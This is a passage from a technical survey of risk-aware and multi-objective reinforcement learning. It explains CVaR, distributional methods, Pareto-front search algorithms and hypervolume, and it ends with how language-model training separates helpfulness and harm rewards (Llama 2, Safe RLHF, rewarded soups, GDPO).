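Suppose an action does 0 or 2 points of damage with equal probability and the limit is 1. Let the utility be 0 if the damage is within the limit and −1 if it isn't. SER applies the utility to the average damage, which is 1, so the utility is 0 and the action passes. ESR averages the utility over runs, and half of the runs score −1, so the utility is −0.5. This ESR utility is minus the probability of breaking the limit, so a chance constraint is a limit on an ESR utility.

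A utility with a sharp cut-off can encourage recklessness once the agent has failed to meet it. Hayes, Reymond and colleagues (2022), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of investment bankers before the 2008 crash, whose salaries were safe but whose bonuses depended on their returns. A banker with losses could earn a bonus only by taking bigger risks. Similarly, a chance constraint does not penalise further damage once a robot has exceeded its damage limit for the run. CVaR does better here because it counts every further point of damage in a bad run.

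### Learning the whole distribution

In *distributional reinforcement learning*, the agent learns the full distribution of returns for each action instead of the average. If $Z(s,a)$ is the random return after action $a$ in state $s$, then

$$Z(s,a) \overset{D}{=} R + \gamma Z(S', A')$$

where $S'$ and $A'$ are the next state and action, and the symbol means that both sides have the same distribution. The agent can therefore learn the distribution step by step and calculate a variance or a CVaR from it. Marc Bellemare and colleagues proved in 2017 that for a fixed policy such updates have a single solution, a result that *Vector-Valued Distributional Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation* (2026) builds on.

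A computer has to store the distribution in a simplified form. Bellemare and colleagues' algorithm, C51, fixes 51 possible returns and learns the probability of each, while *quantile* methods fix the probabilities and learn the returns. *Risk-Sensitive Mission Planning for Multi-Target On-Orbit Inspection via Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Abdin, 2026) uses 200 quantiles, evenly spaced from 0.25% to 99.75%. That is ample for its problem, where accidents are common. But if the robot's second route led directly to one of its two outcomes, even a perfect learner would store 200 zeros, because the 0.1% chance of disaster lies below the lowest quantile. Representing the disaster would take more than 500 evenly spaced quantiles.

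With several objectives, the agent may also need to know which outcomes occur together. For example, an even chance of (1, 0) or (0, 1) and an even chance of (1, 1) or (0, 0) both give each objective a value of 0 or 1 with equal probability. But if utility is the product of the two objectives, the first gamble has an expected utility of 0 and the second 0.5. *Momba* (2026) found that learning a separate distribution for each objective performed almost exactly as well as learning the distribution of their combined score. However, its agents used the separate distributions to recover averages, so the result is little evidence about utilities that depend on which outcomes occur together. *Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning Using Sliced Divergences* (2026) and *Stein Variational Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learn the joint distribution instead. This takes a lot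 of computation, because the standard distance between distributions becomes impractical to compute directly when returns are vectors.

### Tree search for a single run

*Monte Carlo tree search* plans by simulating what might happen next. It follows promising actions through a tree of earlier simulations, adds an untried action, plays out the rest of the run at random, and updates the scores of the actions along the way. *Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Decision Making with Distributional Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Hayes, Reymond and colleagues, 2021) adapted this method to ESR. Its algorithm, DMCTS, adds the rewards already collected, $\mathbf{R}_t^-$, to the simulated future rewards, $\mathbf{R}_t^+$, and scores the run by $u(\mathbf{R}_t^- + \mathbf{R}_t^+)$.

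For each action, DMCTS typically keeps 100 running averages of this utility. After a simulation, it flips a coin for each average and adds the new result only on heads, so the averages differ most when data are scarce. To decide what to simulate next, it draws one average at random for each action and follows the action whose drawn average is highest. When it chooses an action to take outside the simulation, it uses all the data.

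The name is slightly misleading, because these averages represent uncertainty about the *expected* utility, not the range of possible outcomes of a run. In one of the 2022 tests, the outcome was (1, 1) or (0, 0) with equal probability, and the utility was the product of the two values. The averages converged on 0.5, although every run had a utility of 0 or 1.

| Task | What the agent maximises | Result |
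|---|---|---|
| Investing €0 to €3 at a time (2021) | $1 - e^{-r}$, where $r$ is the return | DMCTS settled on the best policy after about 400 episodes, while Q-learning never became stable |
| Catching fish and gathering wood to cook them (2021, 2022) | The number of cooked fish | DMCTS did best, ahead of a policy-gradient method and, in 2022, a simpler tree search, while C51 failed |
| Running a power generator through a storm (2022) | A product of cost, emissions and penalties | DMCTS reached $-1.54 \times 10^{21}$, the policy-gradient method $-1.75 \times 10^{21}$ and the simpler tree search $-1.80 \times 10^{21}$ |
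| Finding treasure among sharks (2021, under SER) | Closeness to a target with no damage | DMCTS reached the best utility after 100 episodes, while Q-learning did not |

The best policy in the investment task is to invest nothing. The task uses the ELA utility curve from the grid-world tests, where strong loss aversion also led to inaction. In the fishing task, the agent has 13 steps, a 25% chance of getting a fish at the river and a 65% chance of getting wood in the forest, and each fish takes two pieces of wood to cook. C51 applied the utility function to each reward separately. One fish or one piece of wood is worth nothing alone, so C51 never received a positive utility. This is good evidence that an agent should evaluate the utility of the whole run, but weak evidence about how DMCTS compares with other distributional methods.

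The generator result is about 12% better than the policy-gradient method's, but a product of costs and emissions is hard to translate into blackouts or money. None of the tasks tests a very rare disaster. If no simulation has included such an accident, all 100 averages leave it out, and their agreement makes them look more reliable than they are.

### Policies missing from the Pareto front

The Pareto front is based on average returns, so under ESR it may exclude the best policy. *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Röpke, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a patient who wants to balance a treatment's effectiveness and comfort, and whose utility is the product of the two. Treatment A gives (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal chance, and treatment B always gives (0.45, 0.45). A averages (0.5, 0.5), so it dominates B. But A's expected utility is 0 and B's is 0.2025, so a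 patient who will be treated once should choose B.

Röpke and colleagues propose a stricter test. Let $F(\mathbf{v})$ be the probability that no objective exceeds its value in $\mathbf{v}$. One policy *distributionally dominates* another if its $F$ is no higher at any $\mathbf{v}$ and it is strictly better in the same sense on at least one objective taken alone. Treatment A does not distributionally dominate B because A is more likely to have an effectiveness of 0.3 or less. The policies that no other policy distributionally dominates form the *distributional undominated set*, which always contains the Pareto front.

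The researchers also give an algorithm, DIMOQ, that learns this set, and they tested it on random problems with two objectives.

| States | Average size of undominated set | Share also on the Pareto front | Average running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13 | 40% | 1 minute 21 seconds |
| 10 | 372 | 6% | 1 hour 49 minutes |
| 15 | 639 | 3% | 17 hours |

These are tiny problems, and few people could choose sensibly among 639 policies. A second filter removes policies that are dominated by a mixture of others, but it still left 53% of the set in the largest problems. Röpke and colleagues' guarantee also covers only users who would rather have one good and one bad result than gamble on getting either two good or two bad ones. The patient in their example has the opposite preference. Treatment B stays in the set anyway, but the theorem doesn't ensure that the best treatment for such a patient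 always will.

### What a safer tail costs

Abdin measured how much average return a spacecraft that inspects satellites gives up when it avoids risk. The spacecraft starts at one of five targets and has 25 days to visit as many of the others as it can. An ordinary inspection earns the target's value, between 1 and 4 points. A high-risk inspection earns 2.5 points more if it succeeds but loses 8 points if it fails, which happens 15% of the time. For a target worth 2.5 points, the high-risk inspection averages 3.05 points. Each agent learned the distribution of returns and chose the action with the highest mean minus $\lambda$ times the variance. The problem was small enough for Abdin to calculate the exact mean-variance front by listing every allowed order of visits.

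| $\lambda$ | Mean return | Variance | Return exceeded in 90% of missions | Chance of a net loss | Best mean at the same variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.96 | 42.3 | −1.21 | 12.9% | 9.38 |
| 0.1 | 7.84 | 28.7 | 0.02 | 10.0% | 8.22 |
| 0.3 | 6.66 | 20.2 | 2.42 | 7.5% | 7.07 |

The most cautious agent's mean return was about a quarter lower, but its chance of a net loss fell by about 40%. Across three training runs with 4,000 test missions each, the worst return improved from −22.6 to −14.8.

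The learned policies fall slightly short of the front, but they are safer than policies on it. The front policies closest in variance to the two cautious agents end in a net loss 14.2% and 11.6% of the time. Abdin explains that policies on the front minimise variance over all missions, including the differences between missions with and without valuable targets. The agents instead penalise the variance that remains at each decision, which comes mostly from risky inspections. Variance is therefore an unreliable proxy for the chance of a loss, even in a problem with an exact solution. Abdin suggests setting $\lambda$ from the loss probability that an operator will accept, but a limit of 5% would require a higher $\lambda$ than any he tested.

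The trade-off can be much less favourable. *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the policy with the lowest CVaR to the one with the lowest average cost in a six-state problem where the agent decides whether to keep or replace something. With normally distributed costs, the lowest-CVaR policy has a CVaR of 15.22 and an average cost of 8.13, compared with 15.47 and 6.01 for the other policy. Its average cost is therefore 35% higher, while its CVaR is less than 2% lower. An algorithm that minimised CVaR alone chose this policy in all 30 runs. When the score also included average cost, with a weight of 0.3 implied by the published figures, the policy with the lower average cost scored better. Both measures are worth reporting, because CVaR alone does not show the difference in average cost.

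*MORSE* (2025) builds CVaR into an evolutionary search for supply-chain policies. Policies trained with CVaR had less extreme outcomes than ordinary ones, while the average could rise, fall or stay about the same. The comparison used one randomly chosen policy from the CVaR-trained set and one from the ordinary set, so it shows that the method can work but not how reliably.

### Training on the worst runs

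Tail risk is hard to estimate because most runs contain no information about it. In 1,000 runs on the robot's second route, the expected number of accidents is one, and there is a 37% chance of none. If there are none, the estimated CVaR over the worst 1% is 0 instead of 10, while two accidents would make it 20. To reduce the typical error to 10%, the designers would need about 100 accidents, which takes about 100,000 runs.

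The standard method for improving CVaR is a *policy gradient*, which runs the current policy many times and adjusts it using only the worst fraction of runs. At the 5% level, it discards 95% of the runs. The discarded runs can include those that went well because the agent found a better way to act, a problem that Greenberg and colleagues named *blindness to success* in 2022.

Mead and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a betting game. The agent starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each with an 80% chance of winning. Betting everything each time gives the highest average, about 268 tokens, but 74% of runs end with none. The worst 20% of those runs are therefore all equally bad, and an algorithm that uses only them gets no information about how to improve the policy. A run in which the agent bet cautiously and finished ahead would fall outside the worst 20%, so the algorithm would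 not learn from it.

Their remedy is to keep every run but count any return above a cap $C^*$ as equal to the cap. The agent maximises $E[\min(R, C^*)]$, where $R$ is the return. With a cap of 20 tokens, winning 1,000 is no better than finishing with 20, so the agent has no reason to gamble for more, but it can still learn from the cautious run. Mead and colleagues prove that this gives the policy with the best CVaR if the cap equals that policy's own return at the edge of its worst fraction. They can also pay the capped return in steps:

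$$r_t' = \min(R_t, C^*) - \min(R_{t-1}, C^*)$$

Here $R_t$ is the total so far. Nobody knows the right cap in advance, so the algorithm gradually moves it towards the current policy's value and keeps it above what an agent would earn by doing nothing. Mead and colleagues report that the algorithm consistently outperformed their baselines in tests that also included a car choosing roads and a maze with a guarded shortcut.

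Luo and Delage instead add a second term to the objective, based on individual percentiles of the return. Unlike CVaR, a percentile lets the agent learn step by step from all the data, though the agent again has to track its past rewards. They report a substantial improvement over the standard method. Greenberg and colleagues simulate dangerous situations more often than they occur. This directly addresses the shortage of accidents, but designers have to know which situations are dangerous and be able to control the environment's randomness.

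### When the environment is unknown

The return distributions in this kind of learning describe *aleatoric* uncertainty, which is uncertainty due to chance. *Stochastically Dominant Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Martin, Lyskawinski et al., 2019) explicitly presents its method as a way to manage this uncertainty, and *LAD* (2026) observes that the distributions in risk-sensitive reinforcement learning come from randomness in the environment. An agent may also be wrong about what the environment is like, which is *epistemic* uncertainty.

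Suppose the robot never breaks anything on a new route if the shelves are bolted to the wall, but breaks something on half of its runs if they are loose. If the owner thinks there is a 10% chance that they are loose, the risk of a breakage on the next run is 5%, the same as on the middle route. Over 1,000 deliveries, though, the middle route causes about 50 breakages and almost never more than 75, while the new route causes either none or about 500. Ten trial runs would almost certainly reveal loose shelves, but collecting more data can't remove the risk on the middle route. If the designers built their simulator with bolted shelves, the agent would learn a distribution with no damage in it and a CVaR of 0.

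A measured front can depend heavily on market conditions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Reliability Based Bi-Objective Portfolio Optimization* (2026) traced return against CVaR in different market periods. During the COVID period, the front moved towards much higher expected returns and greater downside risk, and afterwards it covered a narrower range. An investor who chose a point on one period's front could not count on the same trade-off in the next.

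Li and colleagues' safe-exploration algorithm assumes that an unfamiliar action is as harmful as the data allow. DMCTS instead uses its uncertainty to decide which actions to simulate more, which is sensible in a simulator but dangerous on a real robot. Designers can also train the agent against an adversary that changes how the environment behaves, but Mead and colleagues caution that this makes it difficult to say how risk-averse the resulting agent is.

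## Computing the Pareto front and choosing a policy

The delivery robot has only three routes, so its owner can compare them in a table. In most problems, an algorithm has to search for the policies on the Pareto front, and there may be hundreds. These algorithms differ widely in how much computation they need, and each can miss certain policies.

### Searching with weights

The simplest method trains one agent for each of many weightings of the objectives and keeps the policies that no other policy dominates. It misses policies where the front curves inward, such as the robot's middle route, and the number of agents to train rises steeply with the number of objectives. If the weights are multiples of 0.1 and add up to 1, there are 11 combinations for two objectives, 66 for three and 3,003 for six.

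In *Pareto Conditioned Networks*, Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé (2022) tested one such method, the Radial Algorithm, which trains each policy separately without sharing experience between them. The researchers could not run it on problems with more than five objectives.

Many of the training runs also produce no new policy, since the robot takes the short route at every $\lambda$ below 1. *Optimistic Linear Support* avoids some of these runs by choosing the weights at which the current set of policies could improve the most. For the robot, it would train once for points alone, once for safety alone, and once at $\lambda = 1$, where the short and long routes tie. No route scores higher there, so it would stop after three runs.

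A single neural network can also cover all the weights. It receives them as input along with the state, so experience gathered under one weighting helps with the others. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, argue that one network struggles to serve conflicting preferences. They train a *hypernetwork*, a network whose output is the parameters of another network. It turns a weight vector $\omega$ into parameters $\phi(\omega)$, which the algorithm blends with a shared set $\theta_1$:

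$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_1 + \alpha\,\phi(\omega)$$

The designers can then ask for a policy at any weighting without further training. On five simulated walking and swimming tasks, the method had the best average rank of eight methods on both of the paper's measures, though rivals covered more of the front on two of the tasks. Without the blending, when the hypernetwork supplied all the parameters, the coverage score on the four-legged robot fell from 8.63 million to 1.39 million. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they consider only weighted sums, so their method can miss the same parts of the front as repeated training.

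### An exact method for known problems

If designers know every transition probability and reward in a finite problem, they can compute the front exactly. In *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) allow the agent to choose actions at random. The achievable returns then form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and each corner belongs to a deterministic policy. Li, Ju and Shroff prove that, for almost all problems, policies at neighbouring corners choose different actions in only one state.

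Their algorithm solves one weighted sum to find a first corner, then works outwards:

1. Take a corner policy and evaluate every deterministic policy that differs from it in one state.
2. Discard the dominated ones and compute the faces that join the rest to the current corner.
3. Keep the faces that are on the Pareto front, and repeat from their other corners.

A problem with five states and five actions has 3,125 deterministic policies, but each policy has only 20 neighbours to check. The number of rounds equals the number of corners on the front. Optimistic Linear Support also finds the corners but not the faces between them. With two objectives, one can join neighbouring corners with straight lines, but with three it is harder to tell which corners share a face.

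For the robot, the exact front is the line produced by randomly choosing between the short and long routes with different probabilities, which leaves out the middle route. This is a drawback for owners who want a deterministic policy, as people often do when safety is at stake. Reymond and colleagues give the example of a hydroelectric plant whose managers would reject a policy that might drain the reservoir, however good its average performance.

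### Searching without weights

*Pareto Q-learning* (Van Moffaert and Nowé, 2014) can find policies in a dent in the Pareto front because it compares whole vectors. For each action in each state, it stores a set of return vectors instead of a single Q-value. Suppose one action loses the robot a point and leads to the place where the three routes begin. Its set is (19, −10), (13, −5) and (9, 0), where the second number is safety, written as minus the percentage breakage rate. If another action offers (12, −5) and (8, −2), the algorithm discards both, because (13, −5) dominates the first and (9, 0) dominates the second.

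These sets of vectors can grow quickly. If an action leads at random to one of two states with ten vectors each, there are up to 100 combinations. Reymond and colleagues note that the method works only for small, discrete state spaces. Harland, Vamplew and colleagues (2024) add in *Adaptive Alignment* that recovering the policy behind a stored vector takes a lot of computation.

*Pareto Conditioned Networks* (PCN), the method of Reymond and colleagues, uses one network that takes the state, a desired return and a desired number of remaining steps. Its output is a confidence score for each action. Training repeats four steps, starting with random runs:

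1. For each step of a run, record the state, the action, the number of steps left and the return that followed.
2. Train the network to predict the action from the other three, as in ordinary classification.
3. Pick an undominated return from the stored runs, raise one objective slightly and ask the network to achieve it.
4. Store the new runs, and discard old ones that are far from the front or too similar to others.

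During a run, PCN subtracts each reward from the desired return. If the owner asks for 14 points and the robot loses a point on its first step, it needs 15 from the rest of the run. Of three methods run on Deep Sea Treasure, the submarine task with ten Pareto-optimal policies, only PCN found all ten. Reymond and colleagues also ran it with up to nine objectives.

PCN has a serious weakness for risk objectives when outcomes depend on chance. Nine out of ten deliveries past the glassware end without a breakage, so the stored runs would include some with 20 points and no damage, which dominates the average results of all three routes. If the owner asked for 20 points and no damage, the network would presumably choose the short route, and one delivery in ten would still end in a breakage. *Divide and Conquer* (Röpke, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) describes PCN as a method for deterministic environments.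 In other environments, designers should measure each policy over many runs before they trust it to achieve the requested return.

### Dividing up the space of outcomes

Röpke and colleagues' method, *Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation* (IPRO), rules out regions of the outcome space until none remains that could contain an undiscovered Pareto-optimal policy. It relies on a solver that takes a point and looks for a Pareto-optimal policy better than that point on every objective. One such solver maximises the sum of the rewards under the constraint that the policy does at least as well as the point on each objective.

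In the robot example, the search begins with the best route for each objective, which are the short route at (20, −10) and the long route at (10, 0). Any other undominated route must lie in the box between (10, −10) and (20, 0). The algorithm gives the solver the lower corner of this box, (10, −10), and the solver returns the middle route, (14, −5). The algorithm can then rule out any route that is worse than the middle route on both objectives, because the middle route dominates it. It can also rule out any route that is better on both, because the middle route is Pareto-optimal. The solver finds nothing in the two smaller boxes that remain, so the search is complete.

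The method also limits how much better an undiscovered route could be. Once the middle route is found, the best possible outcomes in the remaining boxes are (14, 0) and (20, −5). Each is at most 5 units better than some known route on any objective, so an undiscovered route can't be more than 5 units better. The search stops when this gap is within a tolerance the designers set. If each objective's range is ten times the tolerance, the search takes at most 19 rounds for two objectives, 271 for three and 468,559 for six.

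In practice the solver is a learning algorithm that may miss a policy that exists, and the search would then wrongly close a region. The search can reopen the region only if a later result contradicts the earlier one. Röpke and colleagues compared three versions of IPRO with PCN and with two methods that condition a network on weights. The table gives the average distance from the worst-covered point on the best known front to the nearest policy found, so lower is better. Units differ between tasks.

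| Method | Deep Sea Treasure (2 objectives) | Minecart (3) | Reacher (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPRO with A2C | 0.2 | 0.54 | 2.84 |
| IPRO with PPO | 0.0 | 0.66 | 5.75 |
| IPRO with DQN | 0.0 | 1.11 | 15.02 |
| PCN | 0.0 | 0.67 | 18.95 |
| GPI-LS (weights) | 5.2 | 0.42 | 8.50 |
| Envelope Q-learning (weights) | 28.6 | 0.42 | 11.41 |

The experiments used three standard learning algorithms, A2C, PPO and DQN, as IPRO's solver. The weight-based methods did worst on Deep Sea Treasure, where some policies lie in dents in the Pareto front, and best on Minecart, which was designed to have a front without dents. IPRO with A2C was close to the best on all three tasks, but it learns one policy at a time and tends to need more experience. The DQN results show how much IPRO depends on its solver.

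### Scoring a set of policies

Researchers need the true front, or a good estimate of it, to measure the distances in that table. The most common alternative is the *hypervolume*, the size of the region that a set of policies dominates, measured from a reference point $r$ that is worse than every policy of interest:

$$HV(\mathcal{V}; r) = \text{vol}\Big(\bigcup_{v \in \mathcal{V}} [r, v]\Big)$$

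With two objectives, each policy and the reference point $r$ form opposite corners of a rectangle, and the hypervolume is the total area the rectangles cover, counting any overlap once. For the robot's three routes, with $r$ at (0, −20), one can slice this area by level of safety, multiply the height of each slice by the highest return available at that level, and add the results.

| Safety level | Highest return | Area |
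|---|---|---|
| −20 to −10 | 20 (short route) | 10 × 20 = 200 |
| −10 to −5 | 14 (middle route) | 5 × 14 = 70 |
| −5 to 0 | 10 (long route) | 5 × 10 = 50 |
| Total | | 320 |

A higher hypervolume doesn't mean that a set is safer. Suppose the search also finds a reckless route that returns 30 points but breaks something on 19% of deliveries. This route raises the highest return from 20 to 30 between −20 and −19 on the breakage axis, which adds 10 and brings the hypervolume to 330. If the designers instead reduced the middle route's breakage rate from 5% to 4%, the original total would rise by only 4.

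The result also depends on the reference point. With the reference point at (0, −100), the three routes score 1,920 and the reckless one adds 810, but at (0, −10) the reckless one adds nothing. Designers who have a limit on risk could set the reference point at that limit, so that policies beyond it add nothing to the score.

A set of policies can also have a high hypervolume despite large gaps. Without the middle route, the robot's set still scores 300 out of 320. In Reymond and colleagues' tests on Deep Sea Treasure, the Radial Algorithm found only the two extreme policies out of ten, yet its hypervolume was 98% of PCN's. Liu and colleagues therefore also report *sparsity*, which is based on the squared gaps between neighbouring policies and is lower for denser sets. Their results for the smallest of their fruit-picking tasks are puzzling because three methods have exactly the same hypervolume,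 although two of them supposedly found only one policy. Each additional undominated policy that beats the reference point on every objective should add some volume.

The *maximum utility loss* is a score closer to the user's interests. Researchers generate many possible utility functions and calculate how much a user with each function would lose by choosing from the set found rather than from the true front. The score is the largest of these losses.

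### Who chooses

The owner of one robot can simply pick a route. When a policy affects many people, Vamplew and colleagues suggest a consultation or a vote, although this takes time and has the weaknesses of voting systems. Another option is to combine everyone's utilities with a formula such as the *generalised Gini* function, which sorts them from lowest to highest and gives the largest weights to the lowest.

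Suppose the robot's owner, a customer and the owner of the glassware rate the short route 9, 9 and 1, the middle route 6, 7 and 5, and the long route 4, 3 and 10. The totals are 19, 18 and 17, so the short route ranks first. With Gini weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on each route's lowest, middle and highest ratings, the scores are 4.2, 5.5 and 4.0, and the middle route ranks first. Someone still has to choose the weights and decide whose ratings to include.

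Giving every person or value a separate objective soon creates too many for the algorithms to handle efficiently. Vamplew and colleagues report that most algorithms are efficient only for a few objectives, and that most research considers two to four. Representing the values in one psychological theory of basic human values would require ten objectives.

### What the chooser sees

People usually choose a policy from a list of estimated average returns. The more policies there are, the more likely it is that some look safe by luck. If 100 stored policies each have a 5% breakage rate and the designers test each one 50 times, about eight will show no breakages. A cautious owner would be drawn to those eight, so designers should test the chosen policy again on fresh runs.

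Even accurate averages can hide important differences in how agents behave. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (Mone, Osika and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a version of Deep Sea Treasure that has treasure on both sides of the submarine. Two policies can have almost the same treasure value and travel time although one goes left and the other right. If the waters on the left belonged to a hostile state, this difference would matter, but the returns would not show it.

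The diagnostic method records 50 runs of each policy. A neural network summarises the states and actions in each run as three numbers, and the method averages these over the runs to describe the policy's behaviour. It then checks whether each policy has the same neighbours in behaviour as in returns, using two scores that are close to 1 when the neighbours match. *Trustworthiness* falls when policies that behave alike have very different returns. *Continuity* falls when policies with similar returns behave differently.

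| Task | Trustworthiness | Continuity |
|---|---|---|
| Treasure on both sides | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Treasure along a smooth slope | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| HalfCheetah, a simulated runner (80 policies) | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot (160 policies) | 0.945 | 0.951 |

The high scores for Hopper have some striking exceptions. Mone and colleagues also plotted the difference in behaviour against the difference in return for each pair of neighbouring policies, and used the plot to pick out policies 50 and 51. In videos, policy 50 lunges forward with large, abrupt movements, while policy 51 stays more upright and moves smoothly. The researchers found several other pairs like this. The two policies they picked out for HalfCheetah, however, looked almost the same to the human eye.

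The method can't determine whether a difference matters, as Mone and colleagues acknowledge, so a person still has to watch the flagged policies. They also tuned the network by hand, and their way of ordering policies works less well with more than two objectives. The method also examines only the front, so it can't recover policies that the search has discarded. If a route past the dog returns 14 points and one that avoids the dog returns 13.9 at the same breakage rate, the first dominates the second, and the search discards the safer route unless harm to the dog is an objective.

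### Switching policy when a person is displeased

People may not want to study a list of policies. In *AI apology*, Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2023) built an agent that switches between learned policies when a user is unhappy. The agent has to collect rubbish in a living room and return home, ideally without leaving a table out of place or running over a cat's tail. The room has two layouts, and in both the agent has to do at least one of these things to finish the task.

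The agent trains for 4,000 episodes, with thresholds for the three objectives switched on and off in every combination, and then stops learning. A simulated user may care about the table, the cat, both or neither, and the agent can tell without error when the user is upset. When the user is upset, the agent checks which objective has just gone wrong, apologises, and raises the threshold for that objective, which changes the actions it selects. Harland and colleagues ran ten trials from each of eight starting settings.

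When the user cared about only the table or only the cat, the agent respected that preference significantly more often after apologising. In the second layout, a user who cared about the cat was usually upset only once per trial. After that, the agent stopped disturbing the cat and left the table out of place instead.

Other results were less reassuring:

- In the first layout, protecting the table often meant abandoning the task. From four of the starting settings, the share of successful trials fell by 70 percentage points.
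- A user in the second layout who cared about both got an apology in all 800 episodes, because the agent kept disturbing the cat. It identified the reason for the user's displeasure almost every time but had no policy that met both demands.
- When the user in the first layout cared only about the cat, the accuracy of the apologies was 9%.

Harland and colleagues consider it desirable for the agent to abandon the task when the harm would be serious. But in both layouts, the agent never learned the harder route that would have finished the task promptly while protecting the more difficult objective. The agent can switch only between policies it found in training, so missing policies limit how well it can respond to its user.

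In *Adaptive Alignment*, Harland and colleagues extend the idea to real reactions, such as facial expressions. Their proposed agent, which they have not tested, starts from a default policy and may move along the front in small steps. Small steps would seem steadier to the user, but large changes would take longer. They concede that the agent corrects itself only after it has misbehaved, and that it may need to make amends as well as change its policy. *MORAL* (2022) instead keeps a probability distribution over the weights and tunes one agent to people's preferences interactively, so it doesn't have to compute a whole set of policies.

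### The risky policies in the set

With a stored set of policies, the owner can switch the robot to the long route as soon as it starts carrying parcels through a hospital, without retraining it. But the set may also include the reckless route, which is on the Pareto front because no other route returns 30 points, and the owner could select it by mistake.

An agent that adjusts its policy in response to displeasure might drift towards risk. A customer notices every slow delivery, but on the middle route sees a breakage only once in 20 deliveries. Complaints about speed could easily outnumber those about damage, and if each complaint moves the robot one step along the front, it could drift towards faster, riskier routes. Rare and severe harm would produce even fewer complaints, and each would come too late to prevent the harm that caused it.

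Being able to switch between policies is most useful when every policy in the set is acceptable. Designers can delete policies that exceed a risk limit before anyone uses the set, or compute only the safe Pareto front. Deletion is simple if each policy is stored separately. A network conditioned on weights or desired returns has no separate policies to delete, so designers have to restrict which weights or returns users can request and test the network's behaviour across the permitted range.

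## Language models trained on separate helpfulness and harm signals

A language model is also an agent, and its policy chooses the next *token* (a word or part of a word) at each step. Developers want its answers to be helpful (the primary objective) and harmless (the risk objective). The two conflict when someone asks for help with something dangerous.

### Training on human preferences

Developers usually train a chat model in three stages, known together as *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF):

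1. The model learns to imitate examples of good answers.
2. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict their choices.
3. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. Under the usual assumption, the *Bradley–Terry model*, the difference between two scores determines how often people prefer one answer to the other:

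$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer with a lead of 2 points wins 88% of the time. The third stage then maximises

$$E\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model from the first stage and $D_{KL}$ measures how far the new policy $\pi$ has moved from it. This penalty keeps the language fluent and discourages odd answers that the reward model happens to overrate.

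A single reward model combines helpfulness and harm in one score. Suppose a user asks which household chemicals produce a poisonous gas, and an annotator must choose between a recipe and a refusal. The annotator has to weigh helpfulness against harm, but the label records only the choice. If half of the annotators choose each answer, the reward model learns to score them equally, even though the recipe is informative and dangerous and the refusal is neither. Developers who want a safer model can't adjust the weight on harm, because the reward model has no separate harm score.

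### Early systems with two scores

Meta trained its Llama 2 chat models in 2023 with one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, and switched between them:

$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_{\text{safe}}(x,y) & \text{if } x \text{ is tagged as risky, or } R_{\text{safe}}(x,y) < 0.15 \\ R_{\text{help}}(x,y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An answer to an ordinary question with a helpfulness score of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.9 if its safety score is 0.16, but only 0.14 if its safety score is 0.14. Extra safety above the cut-off of 0.15 doesn't increase the reward. On a risky prompt the helpfulness score doesn't count, so a careful explanation gets no more reward than an equally safe refusal. Meta reported that 89% of the answers scoring below 0.15 in its safety test set were unsafe, but that 45% of the unsafe answers scored above 0.15.

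*Safe RLHF*, which Josef Dai and colleagues published the same year, treats harm as a constraint. Annotators judge helpfulness and harm separately. The researchers train a reward model $r$ on the first set of judgements and a *cost model* $c$ on the second, and then solve

$$\max_\pi\ E\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad E\big[c(x,y)\big] \le \tau$$

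A Lagrange multiplier adjusts the weight on cost during training, as in the primal-dual method. Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three rounds. Between rounds they searched for prompts that still led to harmful answers and collected new judgements. The share of harmful answers on their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges and GPT-4 rated the final model more helpful than the original.

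Safe answers have negative costs, so they can offset a dangerous one. For example, nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 9 have an average cost of 0, which meets a limit of 0.

*Rewarded soups*, a 2023 method by Alexandre Ramé and colleagues, postpones the choice of weights. The developers fine-tune one copy of the model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, then average the parameters of the two copies:

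$$\theta = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{help}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{safe}}$$

Two training runs are enough to produce a model for every $\lambda$ from 0 to 1. Averaging the weights of the helpful and safe copies usually works because both start from the same model and stay fairly similar. But an equal average may not behave halfway between the two, so developers have to test each mixture.

### What a summed reward leaves out

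Many developers now use *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) for the third stage. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers. The algorithm scores each answer, subtracts the group's average score and divides by the group's standard deviation to get the answer's *advantage*. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. When there are several rewards, developers usually add them and then normalise the totals.

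Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, show that adding rewards together before normalising them discards information. Their method, *group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation* (GDPO), normalises each reward separately and then adds the results.

| First answer | Second answer | Totals | Advantages under GRPO | Advantages under GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Safe only | 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
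| Neither | Safe and helpful | 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |
| Helpful only | Safe only | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

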